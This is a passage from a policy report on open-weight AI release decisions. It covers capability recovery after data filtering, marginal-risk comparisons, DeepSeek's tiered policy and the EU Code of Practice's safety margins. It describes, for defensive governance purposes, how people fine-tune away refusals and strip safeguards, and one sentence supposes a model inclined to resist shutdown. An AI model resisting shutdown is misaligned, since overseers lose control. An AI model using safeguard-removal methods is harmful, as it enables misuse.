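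An attacker may have a larger budget than the one tested. Thousands of training steps can cost little, so computation alone may not be much of an obstacle. Obtaining the training text could be harder, since few people have 2,500 books' worth of relevant material. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is a real barrier, and it would be a weak one for anyone who could collect the material from public sources.

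OpenAI reduced the biology data used to train gpt-oss and found no clear benefit. Casper and colleagues think the results of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it, but say that precise comparison is difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. In the wider research, they find that filtering out an entire scientific or engineering field seems to have a lasting effect, while filtering out a narrow topic, or general tendencies such as toxic language, does not. If only a narrow topic is missing, the model may be able to work out much of it from what it learned about the surrounding field.

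*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a finer method that removes individual tokens from the training data. With models of 1.8 billion parameters, reaching a given level in medicine, the field chosen for suppression, took about 7,000 times as much computation as it did without filtering. The effect was larger in larger models, which is encouraging for frontier developers. A factor of 7,000 is far greater than the 5- to 20-fold gains that Heim and Koessler gave for known enhancements. But if the original amount of computation is small, an attacker may still be able to afford 7,000 times as much, and nobody has trained a leading model this way and published what an attacker could recover.

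### Supplying the missing knowledge another way

Besides fine-tuning, giving a model access to documents can make up for filtered training data. Casper and colleagues report that the models from *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer. A user could supply a textbook, or a search tool could find a paper. Filtering protected these models against fine-tuning but did much less against tools. This is a realistic concern, since better use of the web browser accounted for part of gpt-oss's gain in biology.

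Some methods that suppress knowledge after pre-training stopped the models from using supplied documents, but further training undid the suppression. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that withstands both supplied documents and further training.

A model that never learned biology might still make worse use of what it finds online. Human experts search the web more effectively than novices, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models. Such a test would help with release decisions by showing how much of the filter's protection remains once the model has a browser. Without it, a developer should assume that a capable search tool restores much of what a user could find in published documents, and should test the filtered model with one.

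### Evo 2 and reduced cyber capability

Evo 2's developers left dangerous data out of its training, and outsiders then tried to restore the capability the developers had wanted to avoid. According to GovAI, fine-tuning on a small amount of viral data partly restored it. GovAI concludes that leaving out data slows or deters attackers but does not stop them when the missing data are public and the weights are open.

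Evo 2 is hard to compare with the models in *Deep Ignorance* because it works with genetic sequences and they work with ordinary text. Still, Evo 2 is a reason to doubt that the 300-million-token result is typical. The effort needed to restore an ability depends on how much relevant data the attacker needs and how closely that data resembles what the model already knows. A model with broad knowledge of genetic sequences may need few examples to extend that knowledge to a group left out of its training data.

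Alibaba, Tencent and other developers who reduce their models' cyber capabilities face a different problem. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program uses much the same understanding of code as a programmer who fixes it. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities that filtering may struggle to separate. If a developer removes a model's attack skills but keeps its general programming skill, the model may quickly relearn how to attack systems. The security training in *Cyber-Zero* improved an earlier Alibaba model, but that model's cyber capabilities had not been deliberately reduced first.

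By contrast, OpenAI found that security training hardly helped gpt-oss. A useful disclosure would give a model's score on security tasks before the reduction, after it, and after a stated amount of further training. The first two scores alone would show that the developer had changed the published model, but the third is needed to decide whether to release it.

Thinking Machines Lab treats the removal of knowledge-based dangers as an open research question. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the lab's fine-tuning service. One suggested project is to improve a model's defensive cyber skills, such as detecting and repairing flaws, while improving its offensive skills as little as possible. The announcement also includes a heading on measuring and forecasting risk.

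### Why the results are hard to compare

Researchers have no common unit for how much effort it takes to enhance a model or strip its safeguards. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computation and human effort as measures in use. The choice of measure can greatly change a result. *Deep Ignorance* used an average of 30,000 tokens per step, so a study that used 3,000 tokens per step would train on only a tenth as much text over the same 10,000 steps. Safeguards in both studies could be described as resisting 10,000 steps, even though one had faced a much weaker attack.

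Results also depend on who does the testing. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other teams attack similar defences, Casper and colleagues say, the best hold for only several hundred steps. This may be partly because inventors test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. The 10,000-step result for *Deep Ignorance* comes from the researchers who built the filter. A developer who wants to rely on such a figure should first ask an outside team to try to break the safeguard.

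A tester also has to choose among a very large number of possible attacks. A modest search over five sets of training data, four learning rates (how far each step changes the weights), three lengths of training and two training methods would take 120 runs. At $30 a run, the price of a PostTrainBench session on a small model, the search would cost $3,600, but it could cost far more for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know which combinations a tester needs and which are redundant. An attacker has an easier task because one successful combination is enough.

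Testing each type of modification separately could miss their combined effects. Two recent toolkits let researchers try several forms of tampering on the same model, but no framework covers the whole range. Casper and colleagues also warn that simple changes can have unexpectedly large effects. Fine-tuning on a few examples combined with repeated reasoning has lifted models well above the abilities their developers advertised, a gap that Casper and colleagues call a capability overhang. A worst-case study that devoted its whole budget to long training runs might miss this overhang.

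If a standard test did emerge, developers might focus on passing it rather than on making their models safe. If a company knew that evaluators used 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on a particular dataset, it could train its model to withstand exactly that. Casper and colleagues think the current lack of common tests creates a similar incentive, because superficial safeguards can look good when nobody checks them thoroughly. Evaluators could make a standard test harder to game by keeping some attacks private and changing them between releases.

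If a developer hosted a model for a while before publishing its weights, customers could fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and the developer could see which modifications worked and how much they added. Casper and colleagues suggest leaving the training data unrestricted during such a trial so that the developer can observe realistic misuse. The trial would still show only what customers were willing to do while being watched. Thinking Machines recommends staged releases and has a service that could host such a trial, but it opened hosted fine-tuning for Inkling and published the weights on the same day.

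After release, the main difficulty is the number of models to test. Users publish thousands of modified versions in many formats, and fine-tuning each one to see how capable it could become would be too expensive. Researchers have developed methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights alone. An evaluator could use these methods to identify the descendants of a given release and test the strongest each year, which would measure how fast the original weights were gaining capability. This would miss versions that people keep private.

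## Judging a release against models already available

Thinking Machines published the Inkling weights after concluding that the weights gave attackers no material advantage over other open models, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for releasing gpt-oss. Both companies were estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Absolute risk is measured against a fixed level, regardless of what else is available. A developer who judges by marginal risk alone can publish a model with dangerous abilities if people can already get them elsewhere.

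### When the enhancement allowance cancels out

Comparing models is attractive because it can spare the developer a forecast of later gains. Let *C* be measured capability and *A* the capability people will add after release, for the new model and for the strongest model already available. The new model's lead is

$$(C_{\text{new}} + A_{\text{new}}) - (C_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{old}})$$

If people can enhance both models equally, the allowances for later gains cancel, and the new model's lead is the difference between the two test scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new model solves 42 of 100 tasks, the old one solves 40, and the capability threshold is 60. If later methods add 10 points to each, the models reach 52 and 50. If they add 30, the models reach 72 and 70. The lead is two points in both cases, but in the second both models are well past the threshold.

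The allowances cancel out only if the testers treat both models alike. The next table uses the same two models and an enhancement that adds 12 points to either one.

| What the testers enhance | New model | Old model | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| Only the new model | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Only the old model | 42 | 52 | −10 |
| Both models | 54 | 52 | 2 |

When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison overstated the added risk. A model that passes such a comparison would probably also pass one in which the competing models were fine-tuned. If a model fails, the developer should fine-tune the strongest competitor too and compare them again before deciding to withhold the weights.

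Enhancing only the old model is the more dangerous mistake, and a developer could make it by accident. After a model has been public for a year, people may have removed its refusals, written scaffolding for it and posted fine-tuned versions. A developer who compares the best of those versions with a newly trained model could conclude that the new one is 10 points behind, even though it would be 2 points ahead once the public had applied the same methods to it.

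The same technique or scaffolding can help one model much more than another. A model's gains also depend on how many people can afford to train it further. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as Inkling-Small, so far fewer people could afford to do this. If two models of such different sizes had the same test score, the smaller one might gain more in practice because more people would be working on it.

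A new model can also improve older ones. People can train an older model on the new model's answers or use the new model to pick the best of the older model's attempts. Suppose the new model scores 54 and its help raises the older model's score from 52 to 53. The new model's lead shrinks from two points to one, but the release caused that change. A developer should therefore compare what people could do after the release with what they could have done without it.

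### Closed models as a baseline

OpenAI used a closed model, o3, to judge the absolute risk of gpt-oss, and open models to judge its marginal risk. Using a closed model as the baseline for marginal risk can badly understate that risk. Suppose a closed model scores 60, but its developer's filters and account checks limit malicious users to about what they could get from an open model that scores 40. A new open model that scores 58 looks slightly weaker than the closed model, but it gives malicious users a gain of about 18 points.

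The fair baseline is what a malicious user can get from a closed model with its safeguards running. Testers can estimate this by trying to get around the safeguards as such a user would. If they succeed easily, the closed model should count for more in the comparison.

Even an accurate estimate may become outdated, because the company behind a closed model can fix a weakness in its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. An open model published because a closed one was equally capable would stay in circulation afterwards, and might then be the easiest source of the dangerous ability.

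A baseline of open models is more stable than one of closed models because nobody can recall published weights, so the best open model in a given area can only get better. If a developer tests a model against open competitors and releases the model three months later, the comparison will probably overstate the added risk.

### How small steps add up

OpenAI's researchers themselves pointed out that, when releases are judged by marginal risk, many small ones could carry open models past a dangerous level without any single one adding much. This can happen because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

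Suppose developers accept any release that scores at most 4 points higher than the strongest open model. The threshold is still 60, the strongest open model scores 40, and people will eventually add 10 points to any published model's score.

| Release | Measured score | Lead over the strongest open model | Score after later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | – | 50 |
| First | 44 | 4 | 54 |
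| Second | 48 | 4 | 58 |
| Third | 52 | 4 | 62 |
| Fourth | 56 | 4 | 66 |
| Fifth | 60 | 4 | 70 |

Every release passes when it is compared only with the models already available. By measured scores, open models reach the threshold with the fifth release. With later gains of 10 points included, they cross it with the third, which scores 8 points below the threshold in tests. The gains apply to both the new model and the existing ones, so they cancel out of every comparison, and developers who look only at the differences would miss them.

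Measurement error makes small gains from one release to the next harder to notice. Some of OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss were uncertain by several percentage points, and a real gain of 4 points could fall within that range. Five developers in a row could each make such a gain and honestly report finding no clear advance over existing models.

Under a purely marginal rule, even a developer who skips safety testing raises the baseline for everyone else. When DeepSeek published its v3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the system card didn't mention any safety tests before release. The article said v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and that DeepSeek might have tested it without publishing the results. But it warned that American companies could ask why they shouldn't release a dangerous model if others were going to exist anyway.

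One remedy is to compare every model with the strongest open model as of a fixed date. The second release in the table would then show a lead of 8 points and fail. This frozen baseline would eventually become unrealistic, because developers would be holding back models no better than ones already in wide use. They would then have to agree on when to update it, and the steps could begin again after each update.

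### The case for an absolute limit, and the reply to it

An absolute limit stops the sequence at a fixed level. The argument for it is that the harm people can do depends on the capability they end up with, so a society with no defence against a capability of 62 is not protected by having reached 62 in small steps. The limit has to include an enhancement allowance, since the allowance no longer cancels out. In the table, a developer applying the limit with an allowance of 10 would publish the second model and hold back the third.

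The usual argument against withholding a model is that it achieves nothing if equally capable ones are available. This is convincing when an equally capable model is already public and people can enhance it just as easily. Suppose a developer has a model that scores 55, and an open model that scores 56 is already public. With an allowance of 10 for later gains, both exceed the threshold. Withholding the new model would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model and barely inconvenience an attacker.

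The argument that a release adds nothing because an equal model exists is much less convincing when that model is closed, or when the developer only expects somebody to publish one. Suppose three companies each have an unpublished model that scores 62, while the best open model scores 46, or 56 after allowing for later gains. If each company assumes the other two will publish, each concludes that its own release adds nothing, and all three go ahead. If they count only what is already public, each sees that its model would be the first open one past the threshold. Developers should therefore count only models whose weights are already published.

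The absolute limit and the comparison with available models are compatible if the limit applies to any model that would take open models past the threshold for the first time. A developer can publish a model below the limit, and can make a reasonable case for publishing one above it once an equally capable model is public. The hard decision is whether to publish a model that might be the first to cross, and it depends on the allowance for later capability gains. Developers may disagree about which release crossed first, because nobody knows at the time of release how much capability people will add.

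A company that refuses to release a model first may also lose business and see a competitor publish one a few months later. The delay still has some value if defenders use it. For example, a software company could fix flaws it found with the unpublished model, though four months would do little for slower measures such as screening DNA orders.

The substitution argument also applies better to deliberate misuse than to accidents. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one good model, so a second equally good one adds little risk. The risk of accidents depends partly on how many copies people run and what they connect them to. If a new model tends to resist being shut down, the existence of another model with the same tendency does not make it harmless. Its release adds little risk only to the extent that its users would otherwise have run the other model.

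### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, whose open models have been among the most widely used, published a summary of its systemic risk management policy in the transparency centre on its website. The policy combines comparison against models already available with a fixed limit. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI.

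DeepSeek decides whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model through its website or API. Approval for the hosted service doesn't extend to the weights (Exame, 2026), so a model could be available on DeepSeek's servers without ever becoming downloadable. DeepSeek describes this as a choice of channel and terms, and says it rarely has to decide whether to release a model at all.

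DeepSeek tests any model it plans to publish in all four areas without the hosted service's safeguards, since those aren't included with the weights. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), the company evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its mitigations work. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek examines tendencies as well as abilities because a model that can deceive people poses a different risk from one that is also inclined to.

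DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with reference models.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models available through controlled channels | Analysis against the red lines, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
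| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | Analysis showing a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red line, recorded internally, and committee approval |

The red lines are limits that DeepSeek considers unacceptable to cross. The remaining risk is the risk left after protective measures. If DeepSeek judges this risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

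Comparing models area by area is better than using their overall rank. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took first place on a popular front-end coding leaderboard from Anthropic's Fable 5 within a day of its release in July 2026. Yet K3 trailed the leading American models badly on hard security tasks, a difference that a single ranking would have hidden. A model can also trail on general tests but lead in a dangerous speciality. DeepSeek can't publish a model's weights for some areas and keep them back for others, so the strictest level the model receives in any area would have to govern the release.

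Publishing weights at L2 and L3 requires approval from a new AI Technology Ethics Committee. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it considers them necessary.

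DeepSeek has not closed any model under the policy. It says it remains committed to open weights, which it credits with helping research, transparency and society's defences.

### What DeepSeek leaves open

The levels address the problem of small steps differently. An L1 model can't advance the open frontier, at least as measured on the day of the test, so L1 releases don't add a step. An L2 model does advance it, and DeepSeek then requires an analysis against its red lines. Whether this would stop a long series of L2 releases depends on whether the red lines stay fixed. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears*, reports that DeepSeek calls them prudential commitments, based on evolving expert judgment, which it will update as opinion and international consensus develop. Allowing revisions is sensible when knowledge is poor, but it makes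 the red lines a weaker barrier than fixed ones would be.

A model's level can also fall without any change to the model. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 in some risk area and the closed frontier is at 62. A DeepSeek model that scores 64 is at L3. A year later another developer publishes an open model that scores 66, and the DeepSeek model drops to L1. This is correct by marginal reasoning, since people can already download a stronger model. But if the other developer published without testing, DeepSeek would in effect be relying on that developer's judgement.

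News reports of the policy describe the L3 margin as sufficient or adequate but don't give its size, its unit, the period it has to cover, or any assumption about how much money or skill a modifier would have. If the red line were at 60 and the remaining risk at 58, the reported wording would fit a required margin of either 2 or 30. DeepSeek keeps the record of the margin inside the company, so outsiders will be able to see that it published an L3 model but not how close the model came to the line.

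The reported rules also leave a gap around post-release enhancement. Switching off the hosted service's filters shows what the model does without DeepSeek's supervision, but the refusals trained into its weights may remain. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that refusals can hide a model's knowledge, so a DeepSeek model that refused dangerous questions could look weaker than its open competitors and be placed at L1. The reports of guardrail-free testing don't make clear whether DeepSeek trains refusals away first, and they don't mention fine-tuning a copy of the model for harm.

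Outsiders have had little information about how DeepSeek tests its models. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing the results. Outsiders can at least learn from the new policy which comparisons DeepSeek intends to make. They could check a comparison if DeepSeek also published the names of the reference models, the scores and the size of the margin.

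DeepSeek's restraint would also achieve more if its competitors held back too. Faisal reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have recently disclosed measures to limit misuse of their models. If they all withheld models above a common limit, the argument that withholding one model does nothing would be much weaker in China, though developers elsewhere could still release such models.

### How long a comparison stays valid

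How quickly a comparison goes out of date depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

If those estimates hold, a developer who withholds a model at the level of the closed frontier delays the release of an equally capable open model by a few months. That is roughly the longest delay one company can achieve alone, and it could be shorter if several developers are close behind. If DeepSeek and others start withholding their strongest models, open models will fall further behind, and each decision to withhold will cause a longer delay.

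By the same figures, DeepSeek's middle level is narrow. L2 covers the gap between the strongest open model and the closed frontier, which is about four months on general capability. At the illustrative growth rates of 3 and 6 times a year used for safety margins, a gap of 4 to 7 months equals 1.4 to 2.8 times the effective compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that many of the enhancements they surveyed were each worth more than 5 times the training compute, and some more than 20 times. Many of those gains are already built into current models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a moderate difference in how much effort testers put into each model could move a model from L1 to L3, or from L3 to L1.

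Testing models under equal conditions matters more as the gap between open and closed models narrows. When open models were years behind, a poor scaffold or a missing browser would rarely have changed the ranking. With a gap of a few months, the developer needs to give the reference models the same tools and number of attempts as its own model, and remove their refusals in the same way. This is difficult with closed reference models because outsiders can't fine-tune them freely.

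A comparison with available models can go out of date before release. Two strong open models, for example, came out too late for SecureBio's comparison with gpt-oss. If a developer takes two months between final tests and publication, half of a four-month lag has passed. Developers should therefore check the reference models again just before release and record the date and the list of models. A new open competitor would usually lower the estimated marginal risk but leave the absolute risk unchanged. The developer would still need to allow for capabilities that people add to the weights after the comparison is out of date.

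## What the EU Code of Practice says about later capability gains

The AI Act requires developers who offer the most capable models in the European Union to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, asks developers who sign the code to keep a safety margin that accounts for capability improvements after testing.

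The chapter's testing rules suit open-weight models well, but its rules for after release fit them poorly because they are written for developers who can still monitor, correct or withdraw a model.

### Which models the duties cover

The duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes with capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. EU law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission can change this threshold, and it can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its autonomy or its use of tools.

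A developer may decide that a model needs worst-case testing even though the presumption doesn't cover it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably fell just short of the threshold. Its training took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would come to about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed throughout, and real training runs are slower.

The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues note in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Arab48 adds in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that every open model must still meet the duties on copyright and on summarising training data. Excluding models with systemic risk makes sense because, although anyone can inspect a published model, which is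 a reason to waive some paperwork, an open licence doesn't make the model less able to help someone build a weapon.

The duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, if the duties apply to those models at all. Developers of newer models get no transition period.

### What a provider gains by signing

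A provider that signs the Code can point to it when the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, checks whether the provider is meeting its legal duties. However, Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may also demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. A company that declines to sign therefore avoids the Code's specific promise of a safety margin but is still legally required to assess and reduce systemic risk.

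Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as examples of signatories. OpenAI, Google and Mistral have published open-weight models. These are only examples, so the absence of Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba is not evidence that they didn't sign.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that may shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide. The chapter's wording could therefore also matter to companies that don't sign the Code.

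### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory divides each systemic risk into tiers. It must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Every signatory has to set tiers for four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
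- harmful manipulation of people.

DeepSeek's policy covers almost the same four areas.

A tier can serve as the capability threshold *T* in the release inequality. One tier always lies above the model, so the developer always has a threshold to measure a margin from. Requiring tiers to be measurable would also rule out many of the vague thresholds in company policies, such as "meaningful uplift".

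When the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin must take into account possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of the risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
- the assessment, for example under-elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
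- the safeguards, for example the chance that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert them.

This margin covers everything the enhancement allowance *A(t)* has to cover. Under-elicitation corresponds to the elicitation gap, later capability improvements include both untried and future methods, and the item on safeguards deals with people who train refusals away. The text mentions later capability improvements only as an example, but a signatory would have trouble leaving them out, because the margin has to reflect changes in the sources of systemic risk and the Code lists capabilities first among those sources.

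The phrase about past accuracy is useful because it refers to evidence developers can collect now. Moonshot could compare its own Terminal-Bench score for Kimi K2.5 with that of Composer 2, which was later built from the same weights and scored 11 points higher. A developer with several such comparisons could base its next margin on them.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a release only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must first make sure that they "are and will remain acceptable". For a hosted model, this can mean acceptable until the next test. Released weights cannot be recalled, so for them the commitment is effectively open-ended, although a developer could use the word "soon" to argue for a short horizon.

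The third draft, from March 2025, was weaker on this point. Under it, signatories would have compared the risk with their criteria and used the comparison "to inform" the decision to proceed. In the final text, they commit to basing the decision on that comparison.

The signatory then justifies its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 calls for the report to include details of the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An open-weight developer could name there the enhancement that would exceed its margin, such as modifying a copy to pass a given biology test on a budget of $1 million.

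Measure 1.1 of the Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. This covers their next models, but not when other people's improvements will bring a model they have already published to the next tier.

### How hard testers have to try

Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as "systematically enhancing" a model so that testers can measure the capabilities it can likely attain. The methods in Appendix 3.2 include more computation when the model runs, scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. Testing only the published version of an open model would not meet this standard.

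The Code requires testing techniques that are at least state of the art, which its glossary places beyond best practice, meaning what model providers generally accept. A signatory therefore can't excuse a weak test by showing that its competitors test the same way. This matters because few developers of open-weight models have reported testing modified versions.

At a minimum, testers must also match the elicitation capabilities of the people who might misuse the model and test it the way people are likely to use it, including with the tools already connected to similar models.

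The demands of the first condition depend on the scenario the developer writes. Testers might try only prompts and simple tools for a novice working alone, but they would need something like OpenAI's reinforcement learning on gpt-oss for an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Since one expert can post a modified model for everyone, even the novice scenario should include what experts are likely to publish. A developer could make its testing easier by assuming a weak attacker, but the AI Office could see that assumption because the developer has to describe its risk modelling in the Model Report.

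Appendix 3.4 also requires that evaluation teams have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough staff to notice when refusals are lowering the scores, and adequate time. The drafters suggest at least 20 business days in most cases. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is eligible for the lighter route described below or the company looked for such evaluators and found none.

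The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) assesses eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, against Appendix 3.2.

### Safeguards that people can train away

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and signatories must take their release strategy into account. The Code also treats the release strategy, and how easily people can remove a model's guardrails, as possible sources of systemic risk.

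Some of the drafters' examples of safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, work only if the developer hosts the model, but filtering the training data does not require hosting. Another example is staged access, such as withholding the weights at first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for staged access as the general approach, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risk in context.

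Samwald and colleagues don't say how much robustness is enough, so a developer can't tell whether the resistance to fine-tuning found in *Deep Ignorance* would be enough.

An open-weight developer can satisfy the measure more simply by showing that the risk would be acceptable with the safeguards removed. Measure 7.3 already requires comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. For open weights, the release decision should be based on the second risk.

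### The lighter route for similar models

A signatory can do less work on a model that is no riskier than one already judged safe, which Appendix 2 calls a safe reference model. The reference model must have gone on the market before the chapter was published or have passed the full assessment. The signatory also needs all the information about it that a full assessment requires, so downloading a competitor's weights isn't enough.

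The new model qualifies if it meets these conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The developer must add a "sufficiently wide" margin to allow for measurement error and missing information. If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to use outside evaluators, update its report every six months or publish a summary.

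This route assumes that allowances for later gains cancel out when two models have similar scores. They may not if one, like Inkling-Small, is much cheaper to modify and run. A careful developer would count that difference under the third condition, because the benchmark scores would not reflect it.

A developer might also try to use its own hosted model as the reference for an open-weight model with the same scores. The third condition should prevent this, because publishing the weights removes the hosted model's filters and monitoring.

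The Code is weaker on older models. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had a worst-case test, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. By then, thousands of people could have the newer model's weights.

### An imagined open-weight release

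Suppose a signatory plans to publish a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its next biological risk tier starts at 60 tasks out of 100. All the numbers are invented. The steps before release would be:

1. The company notifies the Commission and confirms its safety framework within four weeks of doing so, and at least two weeks before release.
2. It writes a scenario in which a skilled group spends $1 million on further training to get help with a pathogen.
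3. It tests the published version, which solves 30 tasks. After removing refusals, fine-tuning a copy and adding a web browser, the testers reach 42.
4. It estimates that new methods will add 12 tasks over three years, which brings the total to 54. Since this is below 60, the company judges the risk acceptable.
5. It gives the AI Office a Model Report with the scores, the margin and the conditions under which its reasoning would fail.

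All of this works as well for open weights as for a hosted model, but someone inside the company has to choose the 12. Under Measure 8.1, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development, though the executives who own the risk do run them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the risk responsibility provision most in need of clarification.

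The report's timing is a problem for open weights. The AI Office doesn't approve the release in advance, and a signatory it considers to be acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly sends an interim version that includes the details of the margin. The AI Office could still act on the full test results for a hosted model when they arrived, but for an open-weight model it might first see them three weeks after the release decision had become irreversible.

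After release, the developer's duties lose much of their force.

| Duty | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model (Measure 3.5) | Usage records, user reports, outside evaluators | Leaderboards, software repositories, forums and outside research, with no view of private use |
| Update the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | Retest, then correct the report and the model | Retest, then correct the report |
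| Improve safeguards (Measure 5.1) | Changes reach every user | Changes reach only people who download the new version |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall (Measure 4.2) | Close access | Remove the official download, while existing copies keep working |
| Protect the weights from theft (Commitment 6) | Continues | Ends on publication |

Suppose that 18 months later someone posts a modified copy that solves 63 tasks. The company finds it by watching public repositories, a monitoring method the drafters suggest, but wouldn't have known about it if the modifier had kept it private. The company updates its report, repeats the assessment and finds the risk unacceptable. It can take down the download page, warn the authorities and offer tools to defenders. That is everything it can do under the Code, and people can still use the modified copy, which is above the tier.

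If the Code is read in light of its purpose, as Samwald and colleagues ask, the company could owe an update for enhancements made by other people, even though it had not changed its weights. Signatories don't have to send the six-monthly update if a model's capabilities are the same as before, but the listed reasons for updating a report include further post-training, additional tools and more computation at use. The glossary also treats fine-tuned copies as versions of the same model.

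It is also unclear when monitoring may stop. The glossary defines it as running until the model's retirement from being made available on the market. Retiring a hosted model ends its use, but the developer of an open-weight model could delete its download page and claim to have retired the model while thousands of people kept using copies from elsewhere.

### Who answers for a modified model

The drafters didn't want everyone who fine-tunes a model to take on a frontier developer's duties. Oliver and colleagues wrote that obligations should apply to those who modify a model only in "clearly specified cases", which they left to guidance from the AI Office, and should cover only the modification. A company that retrains an open model would then assess what its own training had added without repeating the original developer's work.

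This would divide responsibility for enhancement between the original developer, which forecasts gains before release, and anyone who substantially modifies the model, who assesses the gains from that modification. For example, if Cursor counts as a provider after retraining Kimi K2.5, it would have to assess whether the extensive training on programming tasks also made the model better at cyberattacks. Cursor could also correct a mistake, since it offers the retrained model, Composer, through its own product.

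Modification can also take a model past the compute threshold. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company modifies it using three times as much compute. If both amounts count, the total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the modified model above the threshold. The first developer never had to set a margin because its own model was below the threshold.

Responsibility for small modifications is harder to assign. A person who strips out refusals or writes better scaffolding uses very little compute, so a rule meant for clear cases is unlikely to cover them, and someone planning an attack won't file a report. Gains can also accumulate when several groups each do a little. One might fine-tune the model, another merge it with a second model, and a third build tools around it, and only the original developer's allowance for later gains covers the combined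 result.

A model's developer may no longer exist when later capability gains arrive. *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (Bryson, 2025) asks what would happen if a company had long been bankrupt by the time people worked out how to misuse its code, or if a hostile buyer had acquired the company. A bankrupt company can't monitor its models or update its reports. This is another reason to set the margin for later gains before releasing open weights.

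### Enforcement since August 2026

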